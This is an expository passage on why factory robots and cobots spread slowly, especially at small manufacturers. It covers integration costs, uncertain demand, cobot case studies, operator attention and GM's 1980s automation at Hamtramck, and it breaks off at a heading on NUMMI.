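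The two studies agree more than Pfeiffer's criticism suggests. One of her interviewees worked at a supplier that dismantled machines and sent them to other sites, along with the improvements workers had made to them over the years. The worker, whose own knowledge was being sent away, said the know-how "just goes along with the machine" and that the people who received it might never wonder where it had come from. This matches how Levitt and his co-authors think a plant learns.

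Knowledge built into a plant in this way is tied to what the plant makes. During the same year the carmaker introduced two more variants of the car on the same line, and defects on each started high again even though the workforce had months of practice by then. Defects on the second variant took four weeks to fall to the original's level. The third still had about 16 defects per car in the last twelve weeks of the year, twice as many as either of the others. Its arrival also raised defects on the original model by almost 30 percent for a time, probably because the people who solved problems on the old car were now busy with the new one.

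## Why small American manufacturers give a robot one job

The car plant that Levitt and his co-authors studied added two variants of one car in a year, and defects jumped each time. A small supplier may change what it makes far more often. Many do high-mix, low-volume production, making many different products in small batches. In *Manufacturing in America*, Berger, Sanneman and colleagues (2020) describe a typical one as selling parts to defense, semiconductor, medical and sporting goods companies.

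The MIT researchers had read forecasts like Frey and Osborne's and expected to see robots moving into factories. Between 2018 and the start of the pandemic in 2020, they interviewed owners and senior managers at 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona and toured the plants with them. Thirty-four of the firms had fewer than 500 employees. Manufacturers of that size make up 98.4 percent of the US total and employ 43 percent of the country's manufacturing workers. The team asked what each company had bought in the past five years, what skills the new equipment required, and what happened to the person who had run the old machine.

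Robots were rare at the 34 firms. One Ohio supplier to the car industry had 105, and its workforce in the state had grown from 120 to 260. Over five years, the other small firms in Ohio had bought one robot in total, those in Arizona three, and those in Massachusetts one, so at most six of the 34 had bought any.

The team built its non-random sample around a list of companies that had doubled their revenue and added employees between 2004 and 2008. MIT researchers had already visited many of them for an earlier project. The team added neighbouring firms in the same industries and found the large companies through contacts and referrals. Fast-growing companies should be better able than most to afford a robot, so this selection probably doesn't explain the low number of robots. But the team visited no car assembly plants, where robots have been common since the 1980s. It also left out numerically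 controlled machine tools and the driverless vehicles that carry parts around a factory.

Nearly all the small firms had recently bought other machines or software, including laser cutters, 3D printers and sensors, so they were not avoiding new technology in general. Several owners volunteered that they would like a robot too.

### One robot, one operation

The few companies that had robots used them for a single operation. One Arizona firm took almost seven years to work out which operation its robot could do well. When the researchers asked why it took so long, the answer was "Hubris." The firm had overestimated what it could get the robot to do.

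Other robots were no longer used at all. One chief executive told the team that robots he had bought in the 1980s now stood in a dusty back corner of his warehouse, and the researchers heard of newer ones sitting idle elsewhere. At a large plant in Pennsylvania, demand for the parts the robots made had dropped sharply, so the company moved the job and the robots to another division. The plant had none left when the team arrived.

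For one family metalworking firm in Ohio, the slow part of adopting a robot was proving that it did the job well. The US Navy had urged the firm to weld with robots, so it bought one to work on large tubular sections. The firm already had a certificate for automated welding, but the Navy took four more years to certify that the robot's welds were reliable. Even then, only five employees, all welding engineers, could use the robot.

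An Arizona company with 225 employees makes some 16,000 versions of load cells, which are sensors that measure force. Robots help make the versions that sell in larger numbers. For others, workers in the same plant assemble tiny parts by hand under magnification, which takes a good deal of tacit knowledge. The managers think this knowledge helps protect the company from the roughly 500 Chinese firms that make load cells.

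Robots can sometimes handle varied products. Artaic, a small Boston company, makes custom mosaics, and its owner programmed robots to place the tiles. The pictures differ, but the robot presumably still picks up tiles and sets them down, so a new mosaic requires new coordinates but no new gripper. By contrast, a load cell of a different shape may need a new gripper, new fixtures and a new way of fitting the parts together. Even Artaic has people lay its sample squares by hand, because it promises customers a sample within two days.

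### Where the money goes

Managers told the MIT team that a robot's purchase price was only about a quarter of the cost of installing it, and the head of MassRobotics, a robotics organisation, confirmed the figure. The rest is integration cost, the cost beyond the purchase price of making a robot or agent work in a particular place. For a factory robot, it covers programming and the rest of the workcell.

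In a German plant, the team watched a robot pack 45-pound leaf blowers (about 20 kilograms). It lifted each one from a conveyor, turned it around for a worker to inspect and lowered it into a cardboard box, which another conveyor took to shipping. If the plant switched to a much smaller tool, it could keep the arm but would have to revise the gripper, the boxes and the robot's path.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a small firm buys a robot for $50,000 and the finished installation costs $200,000. If the robot saves $20 for every hour it works, it has to work 10,000 hours to pay for itself. That takes about five years on one shift of 2,000 hours a year, or two and a half years on two shifts. If moving the robot to a new task then costs $40,000 in engineering, the robot must work another 2,000 hours at that task to recover the cost.

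In general, if the installation costs I, each later task costs E to engineer and the robot saves s per hour, then a robot that does k later tasks breaks even after (I + kE)/s hours. Each later task must run for E/s hours, here 2,000, to recover its own engineering cost, which rules out small batches. A robot could finish an order for 500 parts, at two minutes each, in less than 17 hours and save $333, but engineering the task would cost $40,000. It would take about 120 such orders to recover that cost. A machinist given the same order might need only a drawing and a short conversation, because she can work out how to hold the part and what to do if one arrives damaged.

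Cheaper robots help less than one might expect. In *Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers*, Leigh, Lee and Kraft cite an estimate that the price of an industrial robot fell from more than $130,000 in 1995 to under $30,000 by the late 2010s. In the invented example, even a free robot would reduce the initial 10,000 hours only to 7,500. The new task would still need its 2,000 hours, because none of the $40,000 is spent on the arm.

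The problem is smaller than these figures suggest when parts resemble one another. If the next part fits the same gripper and clamps, an engineer may only have to adjust the program, which might cost $2,000 and pay for itself in 100 hours. A robot can save more than wages. The roofing-parts manufacturer in the MIT study expected one to waste less raw material. Another Arizona firm bought a robot for nickel plating, which is hazardous to health, and could then stop sending parts to a subcontractor who took two to four weeks. One seller of robotic systems said most of its customers didn't reduce their workforce and that their main reason for automating was quality.

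On the other hand, the example leaves out the cost of tending the robot while it runs. If that is $5 an hour, the saving drops to $15 an hour and the robot takes about 13,300 hours to pay for itself.

The same shops were buying numerically controlled machine tools, which also have to be set up for each job. One metalworking firm of 55 people ran new ones alongside Davenport machines that the owner's father had bought in the 1940s. The owner said the old machines were more precise and made more parts, but setting one up took a very experienced machinist about 20 hours. Younger machinists with eight weeks of training could often set up the new ones in a few hours. He therefore used the new machines for smaller orders, but still looked for used Davenports when other companies closed.

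A new machine tool comes with much of what an integrator would have to build for a robot. It has a table to hold the part, a fixed set of axes, an enclosure and a standard way to describe the cut, so a new part often needs little more than a program and a way to clamp it. Because a robot can do many more kinds of work, its maker can't supply the equipment around it in advance.

### Orders that nobody has promised

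Some firms got enough work to justify a robot but learned this too late. One owner, who sold parts to Tesla, told the researchers he would have bought a robot if he had known four years earlier how much Tesla would buy. But Tesla made no long-term commitment, and according to Berger and colleagues, large American manufacturers rarely do. The owner of the roofing-parts firm had once nearly won a job big enough to justify a robot and was still waiting for another.

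Waiting can be reasonable even when a robot would break even on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a customer's order gives the $200,000 robot 3,000 hours of work a year, and the customer has a 70 percent chance of renewing it each year. The expected total is 3,000/(1 − 0.7) = 10,000 hours, enough to pay for the robot. But the robot doesn't reach 10,000 hours until its fourth year, which takes three renewals in a row, and the chance of that is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. The owner would lose money about two times out of three, and on thin margins one such loss could close the firm.

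The economist Susan Helper, who was part of the MIT team, described this problem to a US House committee as a coordination failure, in which a supplier won't invest unless its customers commit to buying enough, and caution that makes sense for each firm leads to too little investment overall (Helper 2026). She argues that some of what small firms describe as a lack of capital is really uncertainty about demand. Her earlier work supports this. Leigh and colleagues report that Helper found in 1995 that car-industry suppliers with longer contracts were more likely to adopt new technology, and that contract length mattered more than sales.

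Uncertain demand would matter less if the robot were easy to move to other work. When a firm loses a customer, it can reassign its machinists the next day, but the robot's clamps, conveyors and program may be useful only for the part that customer was buying.

### Who knows enough to choose the task

Sanneman and colleagues heard similar complaints about cost in Europe, where they interviewed nine companies in Germany, France and Italy, including robot makers and large manufacturers. Even a small change to a production line can mean calling the integrator back to redesign the workcell. Skills don't transfer easily from one make of robot to another, because the makers use 17 to 20 programming languages, most of them proprietary.

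Large manufacturers can employ their own engineers to make such changes, but small firms usually depend on outsiders, and most of the Americans who had dealt with integrators were unhappy with them. One chief executive claimed that integrators win customers by telling them how they solved a competitor's problems. Berger and colleagues couldn't say whether this was true, and they mention research by Helper and two co-authors that takes a more positive view. Either way, the suspicion is awkward because an integrator needs to know how a firm actually makes its parts, which the firm may want to keep secret.

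The European companies chose what to automate in two ways. Some worked top-down, starting from what their robots could already do and looking for tasks to match. Others worked bottom-up, starting from a problem on the line, often one the line workers had identified, and looking for technology that might solve it. The Arizona firm seems to have worked top-down, since it had a robot and spent almost seven years looking for an operation for it to perform.

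The bottom-up companies had adopted more new technology in recent years, and Sanneman and colleagues think the approach works because line workers know the process best. One company built a "Robot Experience Center" on the factory floor so that workers with an idea for a robot could talk to an engineer right away. A research institute said the most impressive robot installations it had seen were ones factory workers had helped develop. In some companies where workers had little involvement, they distrusted or disliked the robots.

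This is plausible given Pfeiffer's finding that workers in German plants routinely fixed problems their managers never heard about. But it rests on what nine companies said about themselves, and nobody compared the cost or output of workcells chosen in the two ways. Companies can adopt more technology without profiting from it. Line workers can also identify a good task but underestimate how hard it will be for a robot. Several companies told the researchers about camera systems that worked in the laboratory but failed in the factory, where a change in lighting can stop production.

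A company also has to know its process before it can automate any of it. A senior manager at a large multinational told the MIT team that when his firm brings networked systems into factories, the software is rarely the hard part. If customers connect a disorderly process, he said, "then you just get connected chaos." He asks them to describe and standardize their process before digitizing it, but they would rather start with artificial intelligence.

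He was talking about systems that link machines and share their data, but the advice applies at least as well to robots. Suppose three workers load the same press in three different ways, each to compensate for a different fault in the parts. A written procedure based on one worker's method will miss the faults the other two correct for. Standardizing the work first would reveal these differences, and the company could then fix the parts or put the corrections into the task specification. But the differences may be what keeps the press running, and a manager who removes them without asking why they exist may end up with more stoppages.

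### Where robots do spread

The survey by Leigh and colleagues seems at first to contradict the MIT study. In late 2018 they invited 8,100 US manufacturing plants to take part. Of the 428 that took part, 27.1 percent used robots.

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The survey included driverless vehicles and robots of any age, whereas the MIT count covered only recent purchases and excluded the vehicles. The survey also had a response rate of only 5.3 percent and overrepresented large plants, which are the most likely to have robots. Plants with 500 or more employees were a tenth of respondents but are less than 2 percent of manufacturers nationally. Leigh and colleagues describe the 27.1 percent as weighted to correct for such imbalances, but it exactly matches the unweighted result (116 of 428), so the true share is probably lower.

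Official figures for the same year are much lower. *Positive-Sum Automation?* (Armstrong, 2022) cites US Census data showing that 10 percent of manufacturing firms had robots, while 39 percent had specialized equipment and 42 percent had specialized software. The survey left out plants with fewer than ten employees, which may explain part of the gap.

The survey is more useful for comparing kinds of plants. In it, 19 percent of plants with 10 to 49 employees used robots, compared with 30 percent of those with 50 to 499 and 45 percent of larger ones. The rate was also 45 percent among plants related to the car industry, compared with 18 percent among plants that make computers and electronics.

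Leigh and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to see which of these differences mattered. Compared with medium-volume plants of similar size, industry, region and other technology, high-volume plants were about 19 percentage points more likely to use robots. Plants making small batches were about 11 points less likely, though this estimate is less certain. Once the model accounted for volume and other advanced technology, the number of employees no longer had a clear effect. A large plant that makes small batches may therefore have much the same trouble with robots as a small one, as we would expect from the arithmetic of the $200,000 workcell.

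Plants were also more likely to use robots in regions that already had many of them and where employers advertised for people with robot skills. The survey can't show why, but managers there can look at a neighbouring plant's workcell, hire someone who has run one and get a faulty robot repaired sooner.

Robots had also begun to reach smaller firms. Plants that adopted them more recently typically had about 48 employees, compared with 162 for earlier adopters, and only 7 percent were related to the car industry, down from 26 percent.

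Sales have grown since then. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of them in China. The US was the second-largest market, where installations rose by 12 percent to almost 38,500. The car industry took just over a third of them, about 13,500. The federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes most of the growth to the food industry and businesses outside manufacturing.

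These are counts of robots, so they can rise even if no new firm buys one. A car plant that adds 200 robots to the 1,000 it already has raises the total as much as 200 machine shops that each buy their first. In April 2026 Helper still described US adoption as low and the barriers facing small manufacturers as daunting.

Integration may be getting cheaper, though. The federation, which represents the robot industry, says that easier programming is lowering deployment costs and opening automation to new customers. The head of Formic, a company that deploys robots, told Helper that it had cut these costs by about 60 percent, mostly through experience at more than 100 sites. Both have an interest in saying so. If the Formic figure held for every new task in the invented example, engineering each task would cost $16,000 instead of $40,000 and pay for itself after 800 hours. The 500-part order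 would then need 48 repeats instead of 120. That would make a new task worthwhile for some suppliers, but not for a shop that makes a part once or twice.

### Counting the cost of change

Ben Armstrong and Julie Shah, who lead MIT's later research on automation and work, think companies often judge robots by the wrong measure. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Armstrong explains that firms which automate a repetitive process often gain productivity and lose flexibility, because changing the process becomes more expensive. He and Shah call this trade-off zero-sum automation. Positive-sum automation, their alternative, aims for both productivity and flexibility. (Armstrong also uses "zero-sum" for the belief that companies gain from automation only at their workers' expense.)

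They propose choosing tasks from the bottom up, including flexibility in measures of success, and using robots that line workers can program and debug themselves. Cobots are the best-known attempt at such a robot. Shah says overlooking the trade-off is a "nearly ubiquitous" mistake.

A manager who compared workcells only by output per hour would always buy the faster one, even when a slower one would save more money. Suppose two workcells each cost $200,000 and will each run for 20,000 hours. The fast one saves $20 an hour but costs $40,000 to move to a new task. The adaptable one is slower and saves only $15 an hour, but its operators can set up a new task for $5,000. If the task never changes, the fast workcell has a net gain of $200,000 and the adaptable one $100,000. After three changes, the fast one's gain falls to $80,000 and the adaptable one's to $85,000. After five, the fast one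 only breaks even, while the adaptable one still gains $75,000.

These figures are also invented, and Armstrong and Shah base their case mainly on factory visits, not on measured comparisons like this. Armstrong grants that a technology's hidden costs and benefits can be hard to know before a company uses it. Shah describes a worker who looks after several robots and says the job is now easy enough that he can spend a fifth of his time thinking about improvements. A company would have struggled to value that time when it ordered the robots.

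Flexibility is also harder to reward than output. In *How companies can pursue ‘positive-sum automation’*, Stackpole reports Armstrong's example of a small manufacturer that trained its workers and tied their bonuses to machining hours, so that they gained from streamlining the process. This led to more productive automation, but the bonus doesn't encourage workers to keep the process easy to change. To do that, the manufacturer could also record how many hours each changeover takes and how often it needs outside help.

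Before buying a robot, a company needs to estimate how often the task will change, which is hard for small suppliers. The owner who sold to Tesla would have done best with a fast, specialized robot because the orders kept coming, but he could not have known that they would. For a firm like his, a workcell that is cheap to change also serves as insurance. It earns less if the big order lasts, but it can switch to other parts if the customer leaves after a year.

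## Collaborative robots and the cost of reprogramming in small firms

A small supplier that can't predict its orders needs a robot it can switch to a different part without calling the integrator back. Cobots often need no cage, and their makers promise that they are simple enough for a machine operator to program without outside help.

*Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 Dutch manufacturers with between 7 and about 140 employees. The researchers searched the internet for firms that seemed to have a cobot and found 29. They kept those that were available, had used the cobot for production work and not just demonstrations, had run it for at least six months, and had people who could describe how the work was done before it arrived. They interviewed 16 managers and 20 operators. They had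 no records of downtime or rejected parts, so the results for speed and quality depend on what the interviewees told them. Firms that had given up on their cobots could not qualify, so the sample probably makes cobots look more successful than they are.

The 15 cobots did seven kinds of work. Six welded, and four loaded and unloaded machines. The other five each did a different job: greasing products at a hinge maker, testing and sorting items at a cable maker, drilling holes at an aluminium firm, packing boxes at a plastics firm, and placing pieces of glass at an assembler of electrical components. In every case an operator put the products in fixed positions, chose or wrote a program, and started it. The cobot then ran alone for five minutes to ten hours.

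### A few products for each robot

Wolffgramm and colleagues had expected the firms to make smaller batches or a wider range of products with the cobot. They found no sign that batch sizes had changed, and only two of the 15 firms had widened their range. Six used the cobot for just one to three types of product. One firm had programs for 40 to 50 products, but these were nearly identical. Batches ran from 10 to 4,000 pieces, and managers at seven firms said they reserved the cobot for large batches to earn back its installation cost.

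A manager at a maker of ship doors and windows gave one explanation for this. For a new product, the firm would have to program its welding cobot from scratch and would also need different drawers (presumably to hold the parts). The manager considers each time whether the time and money are worth it, and "often, the answer is no." A lack of programmers isn't the reason, because 15 of the 20 operators said they programmed the cobot themselves.

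Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing a cobot for a new part takes six hours of programming and four hours of test runs and corrections, all at €40 an hour, plus a €1,600 fixture. The total is €2,000. If the cobot saves €2 on each part, the firm has to make 1,000 parts to recover that cost. Instantaneous programming would reduce this number only to 880, while already owning the fixture would reduce it to 200. A single batch of 4,000 parts would recover the cost, but with batches of 10 the firm would need a hundred orders. The program and fixture can be reused when a customer reorders, which is probably why managers at three firms reserved the cobot for products they expected to make again.

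In *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (2015), Sauppé and Mutlu found a similar gap between the program and its surroundings. They visited three American plants and interviewed 17 people who worked with Baxter, a two-armed cobot that Rethink Robotics sold for $25,000. At one plant, Baxter moved stacks of medicine cups from a conveyor into a bagging machine. A maintenance worker there said the robot was easy to program and the hard part was "the precision of everything else".

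Demonstrations had led the staff at these plants to expect a robot that could sense where things were. Baxter couldn't do so quickly and reliably enough, so they gradually made everything around it fixed and predictable, and left much of its sensing unused. After that, giving Baxter a new task meant rearranging its surroundings. At the third plant, a furniture maker, Baxter had already worked on an assembly line. When Sauppé and Mutlu visited, it was in a separate area, producing nothing while a maintenance worker taught it to pack brackets and other hardware into boxes.

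A new part can also make a cobot unsafe. For *Safety First* (2021), Siebert-Evenstone, Michaelis and colleagues interviewed nine people with experience of factory robots, most of them engineers, technicians or managers. The interviewees stressed that a cobot is safe near people only if its tool and the part it carries are safe too. One said that a cobot moving steak knives is no longer collaborative, and another that a gripper with sharp sides is basically a knife. So when a firm changes the gripper or the part, somebody has to assess the risk again, and the cobot may then need a fence. An operator who can write the new program in a morning may not know how to assess the risk. One interviewee thought the automation industry's main weakness was that people install a safety device and assume the cell is now safe.

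### What the firms and the operators gained

Managers at five of the Dutch firms said the cobot had made production faster, and four of those five cobots did welding. One welded three times as fast as people had, and another halved the time per product. An operator at the second firm said that a person might keep up for the first two products but not for a whole day.

Five other firms became slower, including all four that used the cobot to load machines. Operators at those four thought they could load faster by hand, and one of the firms ran its cobot slowly on purpose to keep it stable. A slow cobot can still be worth having because it can work unattended. A person who loads 30 parts an hour finishes 240 in an eight-hour shift, while a cobot that loads 20 an hour finishes 260 if it runs for five more hours after the shift. Several firms ran their cobots in the evening or at night to make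 up for their lower speed, and one of them produced more than before.

Twelve firms reported some improvement in quality or waste, with up to 2 percent fewer defects. Using a cobot avoids the skipped welds that boredom can cause in manual work. But defects rose at two firms, which Wolffgramm and colleagues attribute to the distance between the operator and the cobot.

The operators were mostly positive about their jobs. The interviewers asked them to sort 12 cards, each naming a feature of work such as autonomy or variety, by whether the cobot had increased that feature, decreased it or left it unchanged. Of the 17 operators who gave usable answers, 13 said that some features had increased and none had decreased. The features that most often increased were specialisation, problem-solving and complexity. Much of the extra problem-solving came from the cobot's own faults, which were more frequent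 than problems in manual work, so a breakdown that managers counted as lost production could also make the work more interesting for operators.

In *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022) are less positive about a similar change at a Danish metalworking firm. Before the cobot arrived, a welder they call Margot placed four curved metal profiles on a turntable, clamped them with the smallest possible gaps, welded them at regular intervals while turning the table by hand, and removed the finished ring. She still places, clamps and unloads the profiles, but now she checks the settings, presses a button and waits behind a curtain for a minute or more while the cobot welds. Cheon and colleagues conclude that she has gone from being a welder to supporting a robot and has lost part of her identity at work.

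The new division of labour also affects the task specification. A wide gap between the profiles weakens the weld, so the cobot's program depends on Margot keeping the gap narrow by hand.

They call arrangements like this "bounded collaboration", because the teamwork people expect from a cobot appears only in part, for instance when somebody steps in to correct an error. A project engineer told them that most of his company's first set-ups turned out to be a robot standing alone and handling parts, which an ordinary industrial robot could have done as well.

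They based their study on 115 customer stories published by two robot makers and on 14 interviews, only two of them with production workers. The customer stories are advertising, so they are unlikely to mention workers who regretted the change. A colleague of Margot's was glad that people no longer had to sit in the welding smoke. Wolffgramm and colleagues spoke to many more operators, but often met them through managers. Neither study is likely to include people who disliked the cobot enough to leave.

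Part of the disagreement may come from how long the cobot runs by itself. Margot's breaks last about a minute, too short for her to start another job, so she loses the welding and gets little in return. A Dutch operator whose cobot runs for three hours can spend that time on a different product. *Boundary Crossings* (2019), a study of three firms in the car industry, found that cobots took tasks away from workers in one case and expanded what workers could do in others, depending partly on how the workplace was organized.

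### What happens when the operator walks away

Operators could leave the cobot to work alone, which was one of its main benefits but also caused the most widespread problem in the Dutch study. In nine of the 15 firms, operators became less aware of what was happening in the cell. They watched the first few pieces, left if these were good, and over time came back less often or inspected fewer pieces. One operator described measuring one piece at 11:00, one at 15:00 and one at 16:30 before going home. If that cell finished a piece every two minutes, a fault that began just after the first measurement would produce 120 bad pieces before the second.

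In five of the nine firms, operators regularly noticed too late that the cobot had stopped. Nobody reported this at the six firms where awareness did not decline. The evidence on awareness and on missed stoppages comes from the same interviews, though, and an operator who remembers missing a stoppage is also more likely to admit to paying less attention.

Operators at those six firms often left the cobot too, but their attention kept returning to it. Some had to finish every piece by hand, or company policy required them to inspect the output. Others worked close enough to see or hear the cobot. Those who could not see it walked past frequently, especially if they thought it was likely to fail.

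The American operators had a similar habit of following Baxter by ear, because their own tasks kept their eyes busy. Silence meant the cell had stopped, and the sound of objects landing in the wrong place meant one part had failed while the robot carried on. This worked only within earshot, so it can't be used for a cobot that runs overnight.

It can make sense to check a reliable machine less often. Suppose a check costs €2 of the operator's time, an unnoticed fault wastes €60 an hour, and a fault occurs on average once in 60 hours. If the operator checks every T hours, a fault runs for T/2 hours on average before anyone finds it, so checks and faults together cost 2/T + T/2 euros an hour. The cheapest interval is two hours, at a cost of €2 an hour. If the cobot becomes four times as reliable, the hourly cost becomes 2/T + T/8 and the cheapest interval doubles to four hours. The total then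 falls to €1 an hour, even though each fault costs an average of €120 instead of €60.

But that calculation assumes that somebody who returns after four hours can fix the fault as well as somebody who never left. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with chemical plants and other continuous processes. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens.

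People are badly prepared both to monitor an automated process and to take over when the machine fails. They learn to control a process by controlling it, and their skill fades when the machine does it for them. They also can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. When the machine fails, the operator first has to work out what state the process is in while it is behaving abnormally. A more reliable machine gives the operator less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the systems that least often need people to step in may require the most training. She also warned that the first generation of operators still have skills from manual work that their replacements will lack.

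The Dutch study supports her claims about attention better than her claims about skill. Nobody tested the operators' skills, and no firm had used its cobot for more than six years. Many operators probably stayed in practice, because they still made the small batches the cobot couldn't handle and dealt with plenty of faults. If so, the narrow use that disappointed Wolffgramm and colleagues also protected the skills the firms would need when the cobot failed.

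This protection may not last. Three of the firms used the cobot to create simpler jobs, which they could offer to people with less training. Someone who has only loaded parts and pressed a start button may not recognize a poor weld, and waiting for the cobot to finish won't teach them to. A skilled welder could check the welds for now, but the firms turned to cobots partly because they couldn't find enough skilled people.

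Trust made the loss of attention worse. At eight firms, operators spoke of the cobot's accuracy or their own programs without mentioning any limits. "If I configured him right, nothing can go wrong," one said. A few good pieces show that the program is correct, but not that a clamp will hold all night or a drill will stay sharp. Operators who had reservations usually had earlier experience with robots. One, who had seen them do "very weird things", was also the only operator who reported that his job had become worse with no improvements. Only three of the 15 firms had avoided both the fall in awareness and this unqualified trust.

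Wolffgramm and colleagues suggest having one person watch several cobots. This could make matters worse if Bainbridge is right that people are bad at watching. It might still work if the cobots need attention often enough to keep that person busy, as the robots in the German body shop did. A person in charge of five cobots that each run untouched for most of a day would have a much duller job.

### Who gets to define the cobot's task

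The studies differ on how much of the robot's task its operator should be able to change. Most of the Dutch operators could write or edit programs. In the three American plants, maintenance staff did the programming, while operators learned to reset the robot and deal with common mistakes. These operators still noticed where the program needed changes. One saw that Baxter "didn't search so good sometimes" and asked maintenance to improve it.

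Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked with companies that wanted operators to adjust the robot's speed as they saw fit, and with others where only trained technicians had the password for the teach pendant. They also interviewed an engineer at a manufacturer who argued for training operators. He said untrained operators learn which buttons clear an error and press them without knowing what the error means, while trained operators can fix the problem without waiting for an engineer.

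The password is partly a safety measure, because a higher speed or a different path can invalidate the safety assessment, and the operator may not know the assumptions behind that assessment. But a firm that locks the program also loses operators' corrections, like the plants that forbade machinists to edit their tapes. It could instead let operators adjust positions and waiting times within limits, and require a second person to approve any change that affects speed, force or the tool.

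Large companies have trouble defining the task too. For *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies* (2026), Curzi, Callari and Lohse interviewed 26 middle managers at European manufacturers, 19 of them at multinationals. One, at a transport manufacturer, said his company had spent tens of millions trying to get such systems into production and had installed just one. Many of the others were still running trials.

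Several of these managers found it hard to say where the robot's part of a job should end and the worker's begin, such as whether the robot should pick up a component for the person to work on, or the person should pick it up for the robot. Most firms avoided the question at first by giving the robot a separate task within the existing workflow, and some put the robot behind a fence.

A robot's task is much easier to specify when it is separate from the worker's. If the worker leaves parts in a tray and the robot takes them out, the specification has to cover only the tray. If the worker hands each part over directly, it also has to cover a worker who is late, holds the part at an odd angle or pulls it back after noticing a scratch. People handle these problems without agreeing on them in advance, but an engineer would have to foresee each one.

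The managers told Curzi and colleagues that the separate arrangements were a step towards closer teamwork. Cheon and colleagues treat the same separation as a sign that the promised collaboration has not happened. Some of the specialists in the American interviews preferred separation because workers are safest away from the robot. A firm that only wants its machines loaded at night has little reason to aim for closer teamwork. It might be worth the trouble for products that change every week, because a person could handle the differences between them. But none of these studies describes a factory where this already works well.

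A cobot's role in the work may also change after installation. *Thing Ethnography in a Factory* (Cho, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied how relations between cobots and workers develop on the factory floor. According to a review on the CHI 2026 map, a website about papers from that year's CHI conference on human-computer interaction, the cobots took on three roles in practice, but the findings may not transfer to other factories.

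Some managers in Curzi and colleagues' study thought first about what the robot could do and later about the workers. As their companies gained experience, they paid more attention to what the workers knew. One said the firm would be far more agile if operators could fix problems without relying on engineers. Another pointed out that this makes the operator responsible for keeping the system running, and that people then wonder whether the robot is there to support them or the other way round. Some workers also asked whether their pay would go down because the robot was sharing the job.

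Even a cobot that does a single job can teach a firm how to specify the next machine. Managers at nine of the Dutch firms said theirs had helped them start or plan further automation. The manager at a seven-person company that makes bicycle axles said you mostly learn what you don't want. He could now list the reach, angle and door opening that the next machine would need, and very few products on the market met all of these requirements.

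## Automating car assembly at General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla in 2018

The Dutch axle maker learned from one small cobot what its next machine would have to do. General Motors (GM) in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017 instead tried to automate large parts of a car factory at once. Both struggled with stoppages and got production moving again partly by giving up some of the automation. Their experience seems to support the rule that a process should be stable before it is automated. A process is stable when it gives the same result every time and the people running it know what can disrupt it.

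GM and Tesla both made cars at the same factory in Fremont, California. GM closed it in 1982, and it reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between GM and Toyota. Tesla later built its Model 3 there. Toyota ran production at NUMMI and concentrated on how people worked, so the plant provides a comparison for both companies' attempts at automation.

### What General Motors got for its money

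When Roger Smith became GM's chairman in 1981, Japanese carmakers were winning American customers with small, reliable and competitively priced cars. The Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution* says Smith blamed GM's troubles on labour costs and believed robots could "do anything". He warned the car workers' union that every extra dollar in wages made a thousand more robots look practical.

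GM spent $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. The case study puts the cost of the strategy at $40 to $45 billion, but that figure probably includes other spending. In 1986, F. Alan Smith, a former GM finance chief, gave $45 billion as the company's total spending on its automotive business since 1980. He also calculated that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend by 1989 would have been enough to buy Toyota and Nissan.

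By 1985, GM's internal reports showed that four years of heavy spending had not reduced the Japanese cost advantage. Faults in computer systems kept some plants at half their capacity. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota as many as 57.7. That comparison overstates Toyota's lead, because Toyota bought far more of its parts from other companies, but GM also trailed on the narrower measure of plant productivity. Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of UCLA found that GM's plants, already less productive than Toyota's, slipped further between 1984 and 1991.

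Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at GM, Ford and Chrysler, blamed American carmakers' cost accounting. They recorded a saving whenever a robot replaced an assembly worker, but counted the higher-paid technicians who kept the robot running as indirect labour, so a plant could look cheaper while its total costs rose. Lutz added that a fully automated plant loses flexibility and costs so much that it has to run at full capacity to earn a return.

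### Robots painting each other at Hamtramck

GM opened its Cadillac plant in Hamtramck, Michigan, in 1985 with the newest equipment available. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* describes what went wrong, relying on *Rude Awakening* by the car-industry analyst Maryann Keller. Painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars. Lines stopped for hours while technicians debugged software. Computers sent wrong instructions, so cars received body parts meant for other cars.

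IndustryWeek presents all this as what Keller saw herself. But how often the robots painted each other is missing from its summary, so the story could describe one morning or several months. The misplaced body parts are more informative about task specification. A system that matches parts to cars depends on an accurate record of which car comes next. If somebody pulls one body off the line for repair without updating the record, every car behind it may get its neighbour's parts, whereas a worker would notice at once that a door was for a different model.

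The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that simply removing the unproven and misapplied technology improved production. Between 1986 and 1991, the plant cut faults per vehicle by 73 percent and raised productivity by 65 percent. Because the plant was in a poor state in 1986, some of this improvement would have come with practice whatever the managers did.

Tibbitts gave most of the credit to employee involvement. In 1989 the plant set aside 20,000 square feet where assembly workers could examine new designs early, and their comments on two new Cadillacs led to almost 300 changes. Engineers also replaced nuts and bolts with parts that snap together, which cut the number of fasteners in one model's bumpers from 217 to 34. Those bumpers appeared on the 1992 model, too late to explain much of the improvement up to 1991. The profile celebrates a plant that had just won the magazine's award,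 and it gives no separate figures for the effects of removing equipment and involving employees. Hamtramck improved a great deal after removing robots, but this evidence doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from removing them.

### Standards written by the workers at NUMMI

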